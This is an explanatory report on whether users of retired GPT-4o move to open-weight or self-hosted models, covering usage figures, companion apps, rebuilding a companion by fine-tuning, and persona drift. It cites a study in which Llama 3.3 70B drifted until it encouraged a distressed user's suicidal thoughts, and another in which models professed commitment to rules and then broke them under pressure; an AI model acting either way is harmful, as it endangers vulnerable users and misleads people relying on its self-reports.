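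The sample has its own biases. Top-ranked posts are the ones other members liked, and a forum where most people talk about ChatGPT may not attract those who run models at home. Pataranutaporn and colleagues make a similar point about Replika users, who have their own forum. The label also combines self-hosting with other open-source use, so some of the 20 posts may be about a model on a company's servers. Most importantly, the data end in the month GPT-5 was released, so they show which platforms people were using before safety routing and the final retirement gave them stronger reasons to move.

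Many more people say they want open weights than appear to use them. Of the 421 current GPT-4o users in Duchesne and Xu's survey, 67% wanted OpenAI to release the model as open source. Most of them also chose a binding promise to keep it available permanently, and only 9% chose the release alone. The demand is rarer when people aren't given a list of options. Of the 27,560 posts Wu found that made a specific demand, 3.5% asked for long-term preservation or independent use, which includes open weights, local use and fixed old versions.

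Both figures are about GPT-4o itself, and people who think like Rui's user would have no interest in another company's open weights. These answers are good evidence that campaigners wanted a copy of GPT-4o that nobody could take away, but much weaker evidence of how many would accept a different model that nobody could take away.

### How many people could have gone local?

A rough estimate can start from the 0.1% of users who, according to OpenAI, still chose GPT-4o each day shortly before its retirement. *OpenAI Retires GPT-4o Model From ChatGPT Consumer App* converts this to roughly 800,000 people, which implies a total of about 800 million users. OpenAI did not say whether the percentage referred to daily users or a larger group, such as weekly users. If it meant daily users, the number would be lower. The 0.1% could also be rounded from anything between 0.05% and 0.15%, which would be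 400,000 to 1.2 million people out of 800 million.

Most of the users in the total used for that percentage could not choose GPT-4o, because it had been available only to paying subscribers since August 2025. If, hypothetically, 5% of users had access, then 0.1% of all users would be 2% of those who could choose the model. The percentage is therefore poor evidence that hardly anyone wanted GPT-4o. Multiplying it by the same total still gives the number of people who chose the model, but that number excludes free users who lost access in August and would have kept using it, as well as subscribers who opened it only occasionally.

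Not all of the 800,000 were attached to a personality, either. OpenAI said it had restored the model for subscribers who liked its warmth and for those who needed more time to move creative work and other tasks. Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026) reported that users were revolting against the retirement partly because the newer model seemed cold by comparison, but did not say how many felt that way.

The next two numbers are the share of these people who left and the share of leavers who switched to locally run models. Nobody has measured either for this group, so the estimate uses a low and a high value for each from the studies above.

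| Step | Low | High |
|---|---|---|
| People choosing GPT-4o each day | 800,000 | 800,000 |
| Share who leave ChatGPT | 2.9% | 23% |
| Share of leavers who go local | 2.4% | 17% |
| People who go local | about 560 | about 31,000 |

The low values come from Pataranutaporn and colleagues' data, with the share of posts that mention switching used as the share of people who leave, and the open-weight share of platform labels used as the share of leavers who switch to local models. Both steps are doubtful because posts don't correspond one-to-one with people, and the data come from a time when users could still hope to get GPT-4o back. The high values are based on the assumption that GPT-4o's last users behaved like the most committed people in the other studies. In the survey by Duchesne and Xu, about 23% of those who had used GPT-4o had already left ChatGPT, and one of the six movers listed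 by Lee and colleagues chose a local model.

The estimate is between several hundred and a few tens of thousands of people. Even the high figure is about one in 26,000 ChatGPT users. A permanent retirement could have driven out more than 23%, since users could no longer pay to keep access. If all 800,000 had left and one in six had switched to local models, the total would be about 133,000. The estimate also omits people who left other services, such as Replika and Character.AI, and doesn't separate people who try a local model for a weekend from those who keep using it.

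The high figure depends heavily on a single interview. The same method would have given zero if that person had chosen Gemini, and about 61,000 if one more of the six had chosen a local model.

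## How many people use open-weight models, and is a stable personality the reason?

By late 2025, open-weight models handled about a third of the traffic on OpenRouter, a service that passes requests on to many hosts. By June 2026, they handled well over half. These figures measure the amount of text rather than the number of users, and they exclude everyone who runs a model at home. People say they choose open weights mostly for cost, privacy and freedom from filters. Some also want a model that nobody else can change, but the recorded complaints are usually about software that stopped working and seldom about missing a model's personality.

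### What OpenRouter's traffic measures

Aubakirova and colleagues analysed records covering more than 100 trillion tokens, the chunks of text (often a word or part of one) that a model reads and writes. Most of their results cover November 2024 to November 2025. Open-weight models averaged about 27% of weekly tokens over that period and reached about a third by the end. The 27% was split almost evenly between Chinese models and the rest. Use of open-weight models jumped when developers released strong new ones, such as DeepSeek V3 and Moonshot's Kimi K2, and stayed higher after the first few weeks. Three of the five researchers work for OpenRouter, which sells access to these models, and the other two work for Andreessen Horowitz, a venture capital firm.

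A third of the tokens may come from much more or much less than a third of the people. Chat software usually resends the earlier conversation with each new message, so long conversations use far more tokens than quick questions. In a hypothetical example, someone who sends a companion 50 messages a day, each with 10,000 tokens of history, uses 500,000 tokens, as much as 500 people who each ask five 200-token questions. Programmers also use a disproportionate share of tokens, because a request about code routinely contains more than 20,000.

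OpenRouter's customers are also unusual. The service offered more than 300 models in 2025 and appeals to people who want to compare or switch between them. Its records don't include people who only use ChatGPT in OpenAI's app. The open-weight share among all AI users is therefore probably much lower than a third.

Roleplay made up about 52% of open-weight tokens, and programming another 15% to 20%. Open-weight models handled about a third of all tokens on the platform, so open-weight roleplay was about a sixth of the total. That makes roleplay the obvious place to look for people who want a particular personality.

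OpenRouter ran a Google text classifier on a random sample of about 0.25% of prompts and responses from customers who had agreed to share data in return for a discount. The researchers never saw the conversations themselves. The classifier read up to the first 1,000 characters of each prompt and assigned one or more categories, each with a confidence score from 0 to 1. The researchers dropped any category that scored below 0.5. OpenRouter's records cover billions of requests, so even 0.25% of them is millions, and random sampling error should be tiny. The discount is a bigger problem because it probably attracted people who care about price, while people who wanted to keep intimate conversations private may have turned it down.

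"Roleplay" is also a much wider category than companionship. Across open and closed models together, nearly 60% of roleplay tokens fell under role-playing games, 15.6% under resources for writers and 15.4% under adult content. Ana, the invented user from the first section, begins every chat with a description of her companion, so the classifier might well label her chats as games. It would give the same label to the chats of someone who plays a different adventure each night and has no single personality to lose. The two published versions of the study also define roleplay differently. The PDF includes adult content, while the web version by Aubakirova and colleagues lists it separately. If adult content makes up the same share of roleplay on open-weight models as on all models, leaving it out would lower the 52% to about 44%.

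### The shift in 2026

Open-weight models overtook closed ones on OpenRouter in the first half of 2026. *OSS models decisively overtook Proprietary models in market share* (2026) compiles the platform's daily totals for the ten largest developers. Closed models' share fell from 60% in March to 40% by mid-June. Use of closed models still grew, but use of open ones grew much faster. The June total was about 6 trillion tokens a day. At that rate, the platform handles 100 trillion tokens, the size of the whole 2025 dataset, in about 17 days.

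*The Thriving Ecosystem of Open Models*, by the investor Tomasz Tunguz (2026), gives a higher open-weight share of 69.1% at the start of June. That figure covers a single week and only the tokens that OpenRouter attributes to a named model. Weekly shares can swing a good deal because a new release draws a burst of testing. The two counts may also differ because one sorts traffic by developer and the other by model, and some developers, such as OpenAI, have released both closed and open-weight models.

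Mozilla, the maker of the Firefox browser, gave a much lower figure in July 2026, when it announced a report on open-source AI. It said that open models accounted for roughly a third of real-world AI use and 4% of the revenue. The usage figure is probably the 2025 result repeated, since Mozilla drew on OpenRouter's 100-trillion-token dataset, according to Carey (2026) in *Mozilla Report*. NeuronFeed, a news feed, credits Mozilla's report with a quite different finding, that open-weight models now carry most of OpenRouter's traffic and fill the top seven places by volume, which agrees with the June figures.

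All of these numbers come from one platform, so their agreement is weak evidence about AI use elsewhere. Tunguz calls open models "a fraction of overall inference" (all the work that AI models do). He attributes their growth to developers who try each new release and keep using it. None of the 2026 figures separates roleplay from programming, so the growth could have happened without any increase in companion use.

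### Counting people who run models themselves

OpenRouter's data leaves out self-hosted models, which could distort even the trends it shows. Aubakirova and colleagues found that models with fewer than 15 billion parameters were losing share on the platform. But those are the models people most often run at home, so their total use may have grown at the same time.

Ollama and LM Studio make self-hosting easier by downloading models and running them on the user's machine. SillyTavern, a chat program for roleplay, can connect to either a local model or a paid service such as OpenRouter, so its number of installs doesn't measure how many people self-host. Most of the weights come from Hugging Face, a website that hosts developers' models and shows a download count for each one.

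Download counts can overstate or understate the number of users. Hobbyists often download the same model many times. When one member of the Reddit forum r/LocalLLaMA released an experimental model called WizardVicunaLM, others trained it at three sizes and shared the results in various compressed formats. Someone who compared three sizes in four formats would add 12 downloads. A company whose servers download the files again whenever they restart could add thousands. But a hosting service may download a model once and serve it to many people.

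Download counts are an especially poor measure of how many people want stability. A person who keeps one model for three years adds one download, while someone who tries every new release may add one a week, or more than 150 over the same period.

Between March 2023 and January 2025, 61,408 different people commented on r/LocalLLaMA, a forum devoted to running models locally. This gives some idea of the size of the visible community. It is neither a minimum nor a maximum for the number of people who run models locally, because some commenters will never have run one and many people who do never post about it.

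A survey of the general population avoids these problems if it includes the right question. Ipsos (2026) surveyed 2,021 American adults in March for the research group Epoch AI, and asked which AI services they had used in the past week. ChatGPT was used by 31%, Google's Gemini by 21%, and DeepSeek by 1%. The list had no option for a model run on one's own computer. Someone who used only a local model would have had to choose "other", which 2% did, or say that they had used no AI service. The 2% also includes users of small chatbots missing from the list, so it is weak evidence of how many people self-host.

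Even with a better question, a survey of this size would include too few users of self-hosted companions to measure how common they are. About half of the adults surveyed had used AI that week, and 10% of those had at some point used it for friendship or companionship, which is about 5% of all adults. In the forum data from the previous section, 1.3% of posts mentioned local or open-source models. If the same share of companion users ran one, they would be 0.065% of adults, or one or two of the 2,021 people surveyed.

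The number of respondents that a survey needs is roughly

*n* = 1.96² × *p*(1 − *p*) / *m*²

where *p* is the share of people in the group and *m* is the margin of error that the researchers will accept, at 95% confidence. For a share of 0.065% and a margin of half that, *n* is more than 23,000. A cheaper method would be to find people with AI companions first and then ask them where the model runs.

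### The reasons people give

The closest look at why people run models locally is Lee, Howison and colleagues' study of r/LocalLLaMA, *Open AI in the Wild* (2026). They collected 52,518 posts and 731,615 comments, used software to group the posts by topic, and closely read heavily discussed threads from the relevant groups. They give the size of this sample as 134 posts in one place and 124 in another. By the first count, 55 posts were about what openness means and why people adopt open models, and the rest were about building things with them.

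Reliability was one motive. One member complained that unannounced updates to a provider's developer interface had broken their workflows. Another had sent the same prompt to the same interface and received very different answers. Both wanted a model that behaves predictably, as do people attached to an AI companion. But these members were talking about tools, and a model can be predictable in a workflow without having a personality that anyone cares about.

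The other motives were unrelated to change. Members didn't want to send private data to a company, and one used a model in therapy work that required patients' information to stay on the machine. They liked experimenting without charges adding up. One calculated that processing 8 billion tokens at home had cost $20 in electricity, compared with $400 from the cheapest provider. Many resented filters, and one compared a restricted model to "a dull knife that can't cut". Their uses for uncensored models included horror stories and erotic roleplay.

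When members did discuss a model's character, they seem to have cared more about being able to choose it than about keeping it the same. In a thread about what they wanted from the next version of Gemma, Google's open-weight model, they asked for user-defined personas, more languages and looser filters.

Lee, Howison and colleagues do not count or rank these motives, so the study can't show whether reliability mattered more or less than privacy. One researcher did all the labelling, though the team discussed it regularly. The posts stop in January 2025, before the flattery update, GPT-5 and safety routing, so the data can't include anyone who took up local models because of those changes.

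Newer surveys do rank motives, but their respondents are developers and companies. According to Mozilla, developers' top reasons for choosing a model are cost and privacy. Mozilla also reports that buyers prioritise licensing terms (31%) and ownership (26%), which it takes as a sign that they want control. An earlier survey, McKinsey's *Open source in the age of AI*, found that organisations were attracted to open models by cost savings, a better understanding of the model and interest from their own developers. The Open Source Initiative's *The AI Era Arcs Toward Openness* lists similar attractions, including privacy, security and the ability to modify a model. Personality is not among the leading reasons in any of them, which is unsurprising, since it matters little for business tasks such as sorting invoices.

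Most of these developers haven't left closed models either. SlashData's *Open models lead developer adoption at 79%* breaks down the survey behind Mozilla's report, which covered 1,494 developers who were adding AI to their applications in May 2026. Half used both kinds of model, 29% used only open ones and 21% only closed ones. Among those who used open models, 51% had put one into a finished product, compared with 63% for closed models. They commonly complained about deploying, maintaining and updating the systems, which a provider would otherwise do for them, and rarely blamed the quality of the models.

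Businesses do care about stability in the sense that they don't want anyone to be able to cut off their access to AI. In 2026 the American government and Anthropic both restricted access to some of the most advanced models. *Open Platforms Beat Power Plays*, a letter in a newsletter from the education company DeepLearning.AI, argues that this pushed many businesses and governments to look for AI "that no one else can terminate". Law Gazette's *US government’s clashes with AI pioneers over national security* likewise describes a revived debate about national control of AI and growing interest in Chinese open models. But a business with this worry can change models every month as long as there is always one it can run, while a user with an AI companion needs to keep the same model.

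### Did GPT-5 push roleplay onto open weights?

The most suggestive figures for the claim that unhappy users move to open weights are OpenRouter's shares of roleplay. Aubakirova and colleagues found that closed models lost their lead in 2025, the year of the GPT-5 backlash:

| Models | Share of roleplay tokens, May 2025 | Share in late 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Closed | about 70% | 42% |
| Open-weight, developed outside China | 22% | 43% |
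| Open-weight, developed in China | 8% | about 15% |

The decline in closed models' share doesn't fit the timing of GPT-5's release well. OpenAI released GPT-5 on August 7, but closed models had been losing share steadily throughout the year, and the decline sped up only at the end of October. If many users had left because of GPT-5, the change should have shown up in August or September. Two other events fit the late-October date somewhat better. Character.AI announced its ban on open-ended chat for minors that month, and ChatGPT's safety routing was a few weeks old. Both were restrictions, though, and the matching dates are weak evidence that either one caused the shift.

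It is also hard to credit GPT-5, because GPT-4o was still available through the developer interface, which services like OpenRouter use, so existing OpenRouter customers kept access to it. A ChatGPT user who came to such a service because they missed GPT-4o would have had good reason to choose GPT-4o, which would have raised the share of closed models.

A falling share also doesn't mean that anyone left closed models. Suppose that closed models handled 70 units of roleplay in May and open-weight models handled 30. If open-weight use more than tripled to about 97 units while closed use stayed at 70, the closed share would fall to 42% without any user leaving.

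Price could account for much of that growth. On OpenRouter, a million tokens cost about $0.39 on a DeepSeek V3 model and $1.94 on Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4. At 500,000 tokens a day, the hypothetical companion user would pay about $6 a month for the first and $29 for the second. Across all models, a model that is 10% cheaper gets only 0.5% to 0.7% more use, but this comparison hides the effect of price because expensive models are often better. It also combines hobbyists, who Aubakirova and colleagues think are very sensitive to price, with companies for whom the cost is trivial.

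Tunguz (2025), in *The Bifurcation in the AI Market*, interprets the same data as a split between businesses that pay for precision in coding and consumers who turn to free models for roleplay. One episode involving a closed model supports the idea that free access attracts roleplayers. For most of 2025, people used xAI's models on OpenRouter overwhelmingly for programming. In late November, the share of roleplay and other general use rose noticeably, at about the time some consumer apps began offering an xAI model for free.

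Aubakirova and colleagues favour the explanation that roleplay is popular on open models because these models have fewer filters. They have no interviews or survey answers to support this, though it agrees with what members of r/LocalLLaMA say. Another possible explanation is new releases, which coincided with jumps in the use of open models.

OpenRouter's users mostly did not stay with one open-weight model as newer ones came out, as we would expect if they had chosen open weights to keep a personality. In late 2025 no open model held more than about a quarter of open-weight tokens, and developers who stopped releasing new versions tended to lose share. The researchers also tracked how many of each month's new users of a model were still using it later. The highest retention they single out was for two closed models, Claude 4 Sonnet and Gemini 2.5 Pro, which kept about 40% of one early group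 after five months. DeepSeek's models had no similarly stable group of users. Earlier research on Hugging Face, cited by Lee, Howison and colleagues, also found that users move from model to model as each new one outperforms the last.

One sign of loyalty in DeepSeek's figures is that some people who had stopped using its R1 and V3 models came back two or three months later. They may have missed how the model wrote, or found that the alternatives cost more. The records also combine all uses, so a small group of devoted companion users could go unnoticed among programmers who switch models every few weeks.

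OpenRouter probably has the data to separate these explanations. When OpenAI shut down "chatgpt-4o-latest" in February 2026, it kept the dated version from November 2024. Any customers who were using the first for roleplay lost their model, while customers who used the second did not. Both groups could see the same new releases, the same prices and the same free offers. The effect of losing the model is then roughly

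effect = (*A*₂ − *A*₁) − (*B*₂ − *B*₁)

where *A* is the open-weight share of roleplay among customers who lost their model, *B* is the share among those who kept theirs, and 1 and 2 stand for the months before and after the shutdown. As an invented example, if *A* rose from 10% to 18% and *B* from 10% to 15%, the loss would account for three percentage points, and the other five would have happened anyway.

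A positive result would show that losing a model pushes people toward open-weight models. To show that they wanted stability, OpenRouter would also have to check whether they stayed on one fixed version for months, even when a cheaper or less filtered alternative appeared. The comparison would still miss anyone who switched to running a model at home, because OpenRouter would see only that they had stopped using their account.

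### When a companion app makes the choice

Many people use an open-weight model because the company behind their app picked one. Janitor AI, a site for chatting with user-created characters, opened in June 2023 and ran on OpenAI's models. It had a million users within 17 days and about three million by September, according to Semafor's *The NSFW chatbot app hooking Gen Z on AI boyfriends* (2023). Much of the chat was sexual, which OpenAI's rules forbid, and in July OpenAI sent the owners a cease-and-desist letter. The founder, Jan Zoltkowski, responded by starting to build his own model from an open-source one. To try to match GPT-4, he trained it on conversations he had picked from the millions on the site.

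Some users publicly mourned their lost companions. Others stayed with OpenAI by opening their own developer accounts and connecting them to the site, at a cost of up to 12 cents for 750 words. One woman told Semafor that OpenAI had already banned her once. If it banned her again, she planned to keep using the same closed model by opening another account with a phone number bought online for less than a dollar.

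Zoltkowski later wrote in The Information that OpenAI had blocked his site and disabled some users' accounts, but that the ban "quietly disappeared" a few months later. An app that moves to open-weight models after a cutoff can therefore move back, or offer both kinds of model.

Do and colleagues include the Janitor AI cutoff among their 30 disruptions and attribute it to the terms of an upstream provider, a company whose model another company's app depends on. Users of such an app can lose a companion through a decision by either company. Running open weights removes the risk from the upstream provider's decisions, which gives a business whose product breaks the provider's rules a strong reason to switch. Janitor AI's founder began building his own model because OpenAI had objected to the content. Nothing suggests that he was trying to preserve a particular personality, and a newly trained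 model would have changed the characters' voices anyway.

Chub, a less restricted rival of Character.AI, also turned to an open-weight model, though no cutoff was reported. It began as a place to share characters and try them out. Fortune reported that Chub launched its own chat service in July 2023 on Llama 2, which Meta had just released.

Decisions like these could move far more people than individual choices do. The previous section's high estimate was that about 31,000 GPT-4o users switched to local models. Janitor AI had almost 100 times as many users when its founder began work on the new model. However, that model was still in development when Semafor reported on it, and some users had already found a way to stay with OpenAI.

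Companion apps may also explain some of OpenRouter's roleplay figures. Janitor AI, Chub and SillyTavern have appeared on OpenRouter's public list of the apps that send it traffic. If one large app changed its default model, or a free model became popular among its users, the open-weight share of roleplay could jump within days. The acceleration at the end of October 2025 might reflect thousands of users' separate decisions or a single app's decision.

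## Can a personality be moved to an open-weight model and kept stable there?

Users who move a GPT-4o companion to an open-weight model can bring its description, memories and way of talking, but the result is an imitation on a different model, because OpenAI has not released GPT-4o's weights. The new model's weights will stay the same for as long as the user keeps the files, although its behaviour can still change for other reasons. If a companion started out on an open-weight model, its user can copy the weights, prompt and memory files to another machine and lose nothing.

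### Moving a companion step by step

One user has published a guide with code, *How I fine-tuned my own AI companion from scratch*. The user's companion, Luca, ran on GPT-4o until OpenAI withdrew the model. The user then trained Google's Gemma 4 31B on 16,050 past conversations and got Luca running on a home computer. "He came back 100%," the user writes. This is a personal report from someone who missed Luca.

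The process starts with exporting the chat history, which ChatGPT's settings let users download as a zip file. A short script then converts the conversations into a format that training software can read. The export keeps the exact words of both sides, but the replies may come from several models because OpenAI kept updating GPT-4o and safety routing later sent some messages to other models. A user who trains on the whole archive may therefore include replies in the voice they wanted to get away from.

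Next, the user writes a character description for the system prompt, covering details such as the companion's name, manner and history with the user. The description preserves only what the user can put into words, so it misses habits the user would recognise but has never consciously noticed, such as the usual length of replies or the timing of jokes.

Years of chats are too long for a model to read at once, so the user also needs a searchable memory. The software cuts old conversations into chunks and turns each into an embedding, a list of numbers that represents its meaning. When the user sends a message, the software finds the chunks whose numbers are closest to those of the message and adds them to the prompt. SillyTavern can also insert a note whenever the user types a chosen keyword, such as a pet's name. A searchable memory preserves facts and exact wording, but the model can use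 them only if the search finds them.

Some users will have only the notes that ChatGPT wrote about them, without the conversations behind the notes. Goyal and Ray (2026), in *Does Your Agent's Memory Survive a Model Upgrade?*, tested how well such notes work when a different model reads them. They used 48 artificial histories, each with 160 questions, and two small open-weight models, Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen2.5 7B. Their measure compares a model's accuracy on inherited memory with its accuracy on memory it wrote itself:

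retained performance = (accuracy on inherited memory − chance) / (accuracy on own memory − chance)

For example, if guessing scored zero and a model answered 60% of questions correctly from its own notes but 48% from another model's, it would keep 80% of its performance.

Swapping models made almost no difference when the memory was a structured list of facts. With notes in ordinary prose, accuracy rose by 9.9 percentage points in one direction and fell by 13.3 in the other. In an earlier check, Qwen's notes had kept more of the necessary evidence than Llama's, so a model may benefit from inheriting a better note-taker's notes. Most of the notes' errors were omissions. When Goyal and Ray tried to repair the notes without the original history, they didn't restore 90% of normal performance in any of the 48 cases. With the history, they did so in 34 of 48 cases in one direction. The questions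 were about facts, so the results don't show whether a running joke survives, but they are a good reason for users to export their conversations as well as their memories.

For a closer match, the user can fine-tune the model by training it further on the old exchanges. The software feeds in a conversation up to one of the companion's replies, then adjusts the weights to make the words of that reply more likely. After thousands of examples, the model tends to write in the companion's style without instructions. Luca's user may have been counting individual exchanges, since 16,050 separate conversations over the roughly 21 months that ChatGPT offered GPT-4o would be about 25 a day.

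Hobbyists often use a cheaper method called LoRA (low-rank adaptation), which leaves the original weights alone and trains a small correction to them:

adjusted weights = *W* + *BA*

If *W* is a 4,096 by 4,096 grid, it holds about 16.8 million numbers. *B* could be 4,096 by 16 and *A* 16 by 4,096, which together hold about 131,000 numbers, less than 1% as many. The user can store the correction as a separate file, but it works only with the model they trained it for, so they have to train again if they move to a newer open-weight model.

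Fine-tuning usually teaches style more reliably than facts, so the user still needs the memory store. Fine-tuning also takes time and money, and can weaken the model's built-in safeguards.

A fine-tuned character seems more stable than one defined only in a prompt. In *Open Character Training*, Maiya, Bartsch and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned three open-weight models to adopt 11 personas, including humorous, deeply caring and malevolent ones. These personas were harder to break with prompts designed to do so than personas created with a system prompt or by adjusting the model's internal activity, and the models lost little or no general ability. However, the researchers created new characters, which is easier than reproducing one a user already knows well.

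One experiment came closer to what Luca's user attempted by moving a persona from GPT-4o to Llama 3.3 70B. The original model correctly distinguished its own answers from the copy's only 26 times out of 50. This is weak evidence that the copy was good, because the original model usually mistook answers from ordinary GPT-4o, given the persona's prompt, for its own.

Other users have had more modest goals. In *Reconstructing GPT-4o-like Assistant*, a thread on Hugging Face's forum, Giorgi asked how to rebuild an assistant from saved chats in Georgian and English using the much smaller Mistral 7B. One member listed steps much like those above but thought it impossible to copy GPT-4o's knowledge and depth of thought. Project-4o, a community effort, is trying to capture only the feel of GPT-4o in a model with 3 to 7 billion parameters. Its repository describes goals and a method but contains no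 released model.

### Why the copy sounds different

A system prompt changes what a model reads but leaves its trained habits in place. OpenAI explains in *Where the goblins came from* that its training had rewarded mentions of goblins and similar creatures. GPT-5.5 was already in training when OpenAI found the cause, so the company added an instruction to Codex, its coding tool, to suppress the habit. Users who like the goblins can get them back by running a command that removes the instruction. A companion's description works the same way, masking the new model's habits without removing them.

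How much a description changes depends on the model. Kang, Hsu and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Identity-Preserving LLM Agents under Model Transition*, gave three open-weight models the same persona, an office assistant who never bends the rules, and the same memories of resisting pressure. They then presented the models with workplace dilemmas and challenged their answers. This is how often each model still followed the rules:

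| Model | Without the persona and memories | With them |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma 4 31B | 91.2% | 97.1% |
| DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash | 93.3% | 94.5% |
| GLM-5.3-Flash | 94.0% | 93.8% |

Only Gemma, the model Luca's user chose, clearly changed. With the persona in place, Gemma differed from both DeepSeek and GLM by more than repeated runs of the same model differed from each other, while DeepSeek and GLM were about the same as each other. The differences are small, and the one between Gemma and DeepSeek is barely statistically significant. The study measured obedience to rules, so it is indirect evidence about warmth or humour.

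Before each dilemma, Kang and colleagues asked the model how it would handle a conflict between policy and pressure. Every model expressed a strong commitment to the rules in every run, including the runs in which it then broke them. This side result may matter more to people with companions, because it means that asking a rebuilt companion whether it is still the same person is a poor test. The researchers also tried telling the models that their "backend infrastructure" had changed but their identity had not, which made no clear difference to their behavior.

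Even OpenAI might not be able to train another GPT-4o. The Decoder's *Why GPT-4o's "personality" can't be recreated* reports that an OpenAI developer known as Roon said a model's personality can shift with every training run, even on the same data, because training involves random elements. Copying finished weights is not random, so OpenAI could bring back GPT-4o by running the old files. Luca's user did not have those files, and a second attempt with the same chats might have produced a slightly different Luca.

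Users may also get used to the difference. Hwang, Li and colleagues (2025), in *How AI Companionship Develops*, had 110 people with AI companions use a new, generic chatbot. By the third week, their perceptions of the chatbot had moved significantly closer to their perceptions of their own companions. Someone who spends weeks rebuilding and testing a companion could have the same change in perception and attribute that to the quality of the copy.

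A blind test would separate the two explanations. The user would keep some old exchanges out of the training data, have the copy answer the same messages, and try to pick the original reply from each pair. Someone who couldn't tell them apart would be right about half the time, provided they didn't remember the old replies. Fifty pairs would be too few, because a score of 26 out of 50 has a 95% interval of roughly 38% to 66%, so the user might still be able to spot the original two times in three. With 400 pairs, the margin would be about five percentage points either way.

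### How a character fades during a conversation

Researchers call the match between a model's replies and its assigned character persona fidelity, and a gradual departure from that character persona drift. *SPASM* (2026) measures drift by putting the same questions about the character's concerns, emotions and motivation to the model at intervals. It turns the answers into embeddings and compares each with the baseline answer:

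drift at turn *t* = 1 − cos(*θ*)

Here *θ* is the angle between the two embeddings. Drift is 0 if they point in the same direction and 1 if they are at right angles. The measure captures changes in meaning, so it could miss a companion that says the same things in a colder tone.

In *Persistent Personas?*, Luz de Araujo, Hedderich and colleagues (2025) also measured style. They assigned eight fictional characters to seven models, six of them open-weight, and ran each conversation for over 100 rounds. Another model graded the replies for style, knowledge of the character's background and staying in character. At ten points in each conversation, the researchers also ran separate tests, including a personality interview.

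All three grades fell as the conversations went on. The characters' personality traits also moved closer to those of the same model with no character assigned, which suggests that the trained default was returning. The conversations were well within the length each model could read, so the character description was still in the input. The grading was reasonably reliable, since the grader agreed substantially with a human on a sample of 250 ratings.

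Fidelity to the character fell faster when the user wanted practical help, such as a recipe or a travel plan, than when the conversation was about the character. People with companions may therefore notice less fading in an intimate chat than when they ask the companion to plan a holiday. The test conversations were longer than 99.99% of those in a large collection of real chats. Few people will talk for that long in one sitting, but someone who keeps a single chat open for months could reach that length.

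Drift can also begin much earlier. *Prompting Against Persona Drift* (2026) cites a 2024 study by Li and colleagues that found significant drift within eight rounds. They suggested that the system prompt loses influence as other text accumulates. For example, a 500-token description makes up a quarter of a 2,000-token conversation but only 0.5% of a 100,000-token one. These percentages only illustrate the idea, because the description's influence doesn't depend simply on its share of the text.

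Emotional conversations can move a model away from its default persona. Lu, Gallagher and colleagues (2026), in *The Assistant Axis*, recorded the internal activity of three open-weight models as they played 275 roles. The roles differed mainly along one axis, with ghosts and bards at one end and consultants and reviewers at the other. The models' normal assistant persona was near the consultants. The models stayed there during coding and how-to questions, but drifted away in response to emotional disclosures and questions about their own nature. In one simulated conversation with a distressed user, Llama 3.3 70B drifted until it encouraged suicidal thoughts.

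A companion's personality can drift even though the model's weights stay the same. It can fade into a generic assistant when the user keeps asking for help with practical tasks, or become stranger when the user confides in it for hours. Lu and colleagues reduced harmful drift by limiting how far the model's internal activity could move along the line. Users who host their own model have the access they would need to do this, but the method as tested keeps a model close to its ordinary assistant persona, which is probably not what someone with a companion wants.

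How stable a personality is also depends on the model. *ContextEcho* (2026) tested 23 models at 12 points in a long coding session and found that their average drift ranged from almost none to 0.83 points on a scale from 0 to 3. Coding is very different from companionship, but Venkit and colleagues found a similar problem when they audited AI companions. According to a summary by Kang and colleagues, the audit covered 2,008 long conversations with 27 personas, and no model reliably kept its persona.

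### What frozen weights keep fixed

Pataranutaporn and colleagues found that about 22% of the discussions of model changes on r/MyBoyfriendIsAI were about drift within a version that was supposed to be stable. ChatGPT users can't tell whether such a change comes from the length of the conversation, an edited system prompt or new weights. People who host their own model can at least rule out new weights. They can compute a checksum, a short code that changes if even one number in the file does, and compare it with the checksum from the day they downloaded the model.

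Compression may already have made the file different from the model its developer trained. At the usual 16 bits per parameter, a model with 31 billion parameters takes up 62 gigabytes, more than most home graphics cards can hold. Quantization compresses the model by storing each parameter with fewer bits. At 4 bits, it takes up about 15.5 gigabytes.

Moderate compression seems to do little damage to a personality. Fu, Li and colleagues (2026), in *When Personality Meets Quantization*, gave six open-weight models a 60-question Myers-Briggs test, which sorts people into 16 personality types. They compared each original with two 4-bit versions. Nine of the 12 compressed versions got the same type as the original, and the other three differed by one letter. At 2 bits, the models became less consistent when told to adopt a particular type.

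However, every version of every model came out as one of only two types, so the test could hardly distinguish Luca from any other warm companion. *ACE-Compression* (2026) used role-play tests, which are closer to what users care about, and also found that quantization usually causes only small shifts. Sparse compression, which removes some parameters or sets them to zero, flattened the characters much more. A person who self-hosts can keep the same compressed version, while a hosting service may switch to a smaller one to save money.

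Sampling settings matter as well. A model scores every possible next token, and the program uses those scores to pick one. The main setting is called temperature:

probability of a token ∝ exp(score / temperature)

Suppose that at temperature 1 a companion has a 75% chance of calling the user "darling" and a 25% chance of saying "friend". The chance of "darling" rises to 90% at temperature 0.5 and falls to about 63% at 2. The companion becomes more predictable at the lower temperature and more erratic at the higher one, even though its weights are the same. Fu and colleagues also shifted a model's measured personality by changing how it arrives at its answer, with an experimental technique that ordinary chat programs don't offer.

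An update to the program that runs the model can change these settings, the format in which the model receives messages, or the way the program shortens a long chat. Users can avoid this by keeping the old program, but they can't sensibly freeze the companion's memory, because a companion that remembers nothing new would soon seem broken. Each note added to the memory becomes part of what the model reads later, so a bad summary of one quarrel can affect the companion's tone for weeks.

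Upgrading the memory search can go wrong without warning. Goyal and Ray replaced the program that creates the embeddings with a newer version. Converting the whole memory store raised accuracy by 11.9 percentage points, but converting half of it added only 5.0. The old and new embeddings had the same length, so the search ran without an error. To someone with an AI companion, the memories it missed would probably look like forgetfulness.

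### A fixed version from the provider

For a while, a dated model version on OpenAI's developer interface offers much the same stability as a model run at home. Ted Sanders, a research manager at OpenAI, said in a June 2025 comment reposted by Willison (2025) that the company never silently changes models on the interface, apart from "chatgpt-4o-latest". Long conversations and memory edits can still change a companion's behaviour in either case.

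OpenAI will soon shut down the last dated versions of GPT-4o. The oldest, from May 2024, was due to shut down on October 23, 2026, according to Digital Matters' *OpenAI Shuts Off Seventeen Models on October 23* (2026). OpenAI will shut down the other two, from August and November 2024, on January 14, 2027, when the newest will be just under 26 months old. It announced the January date three months ahead, half the notice its policy normally promises for generally available models.

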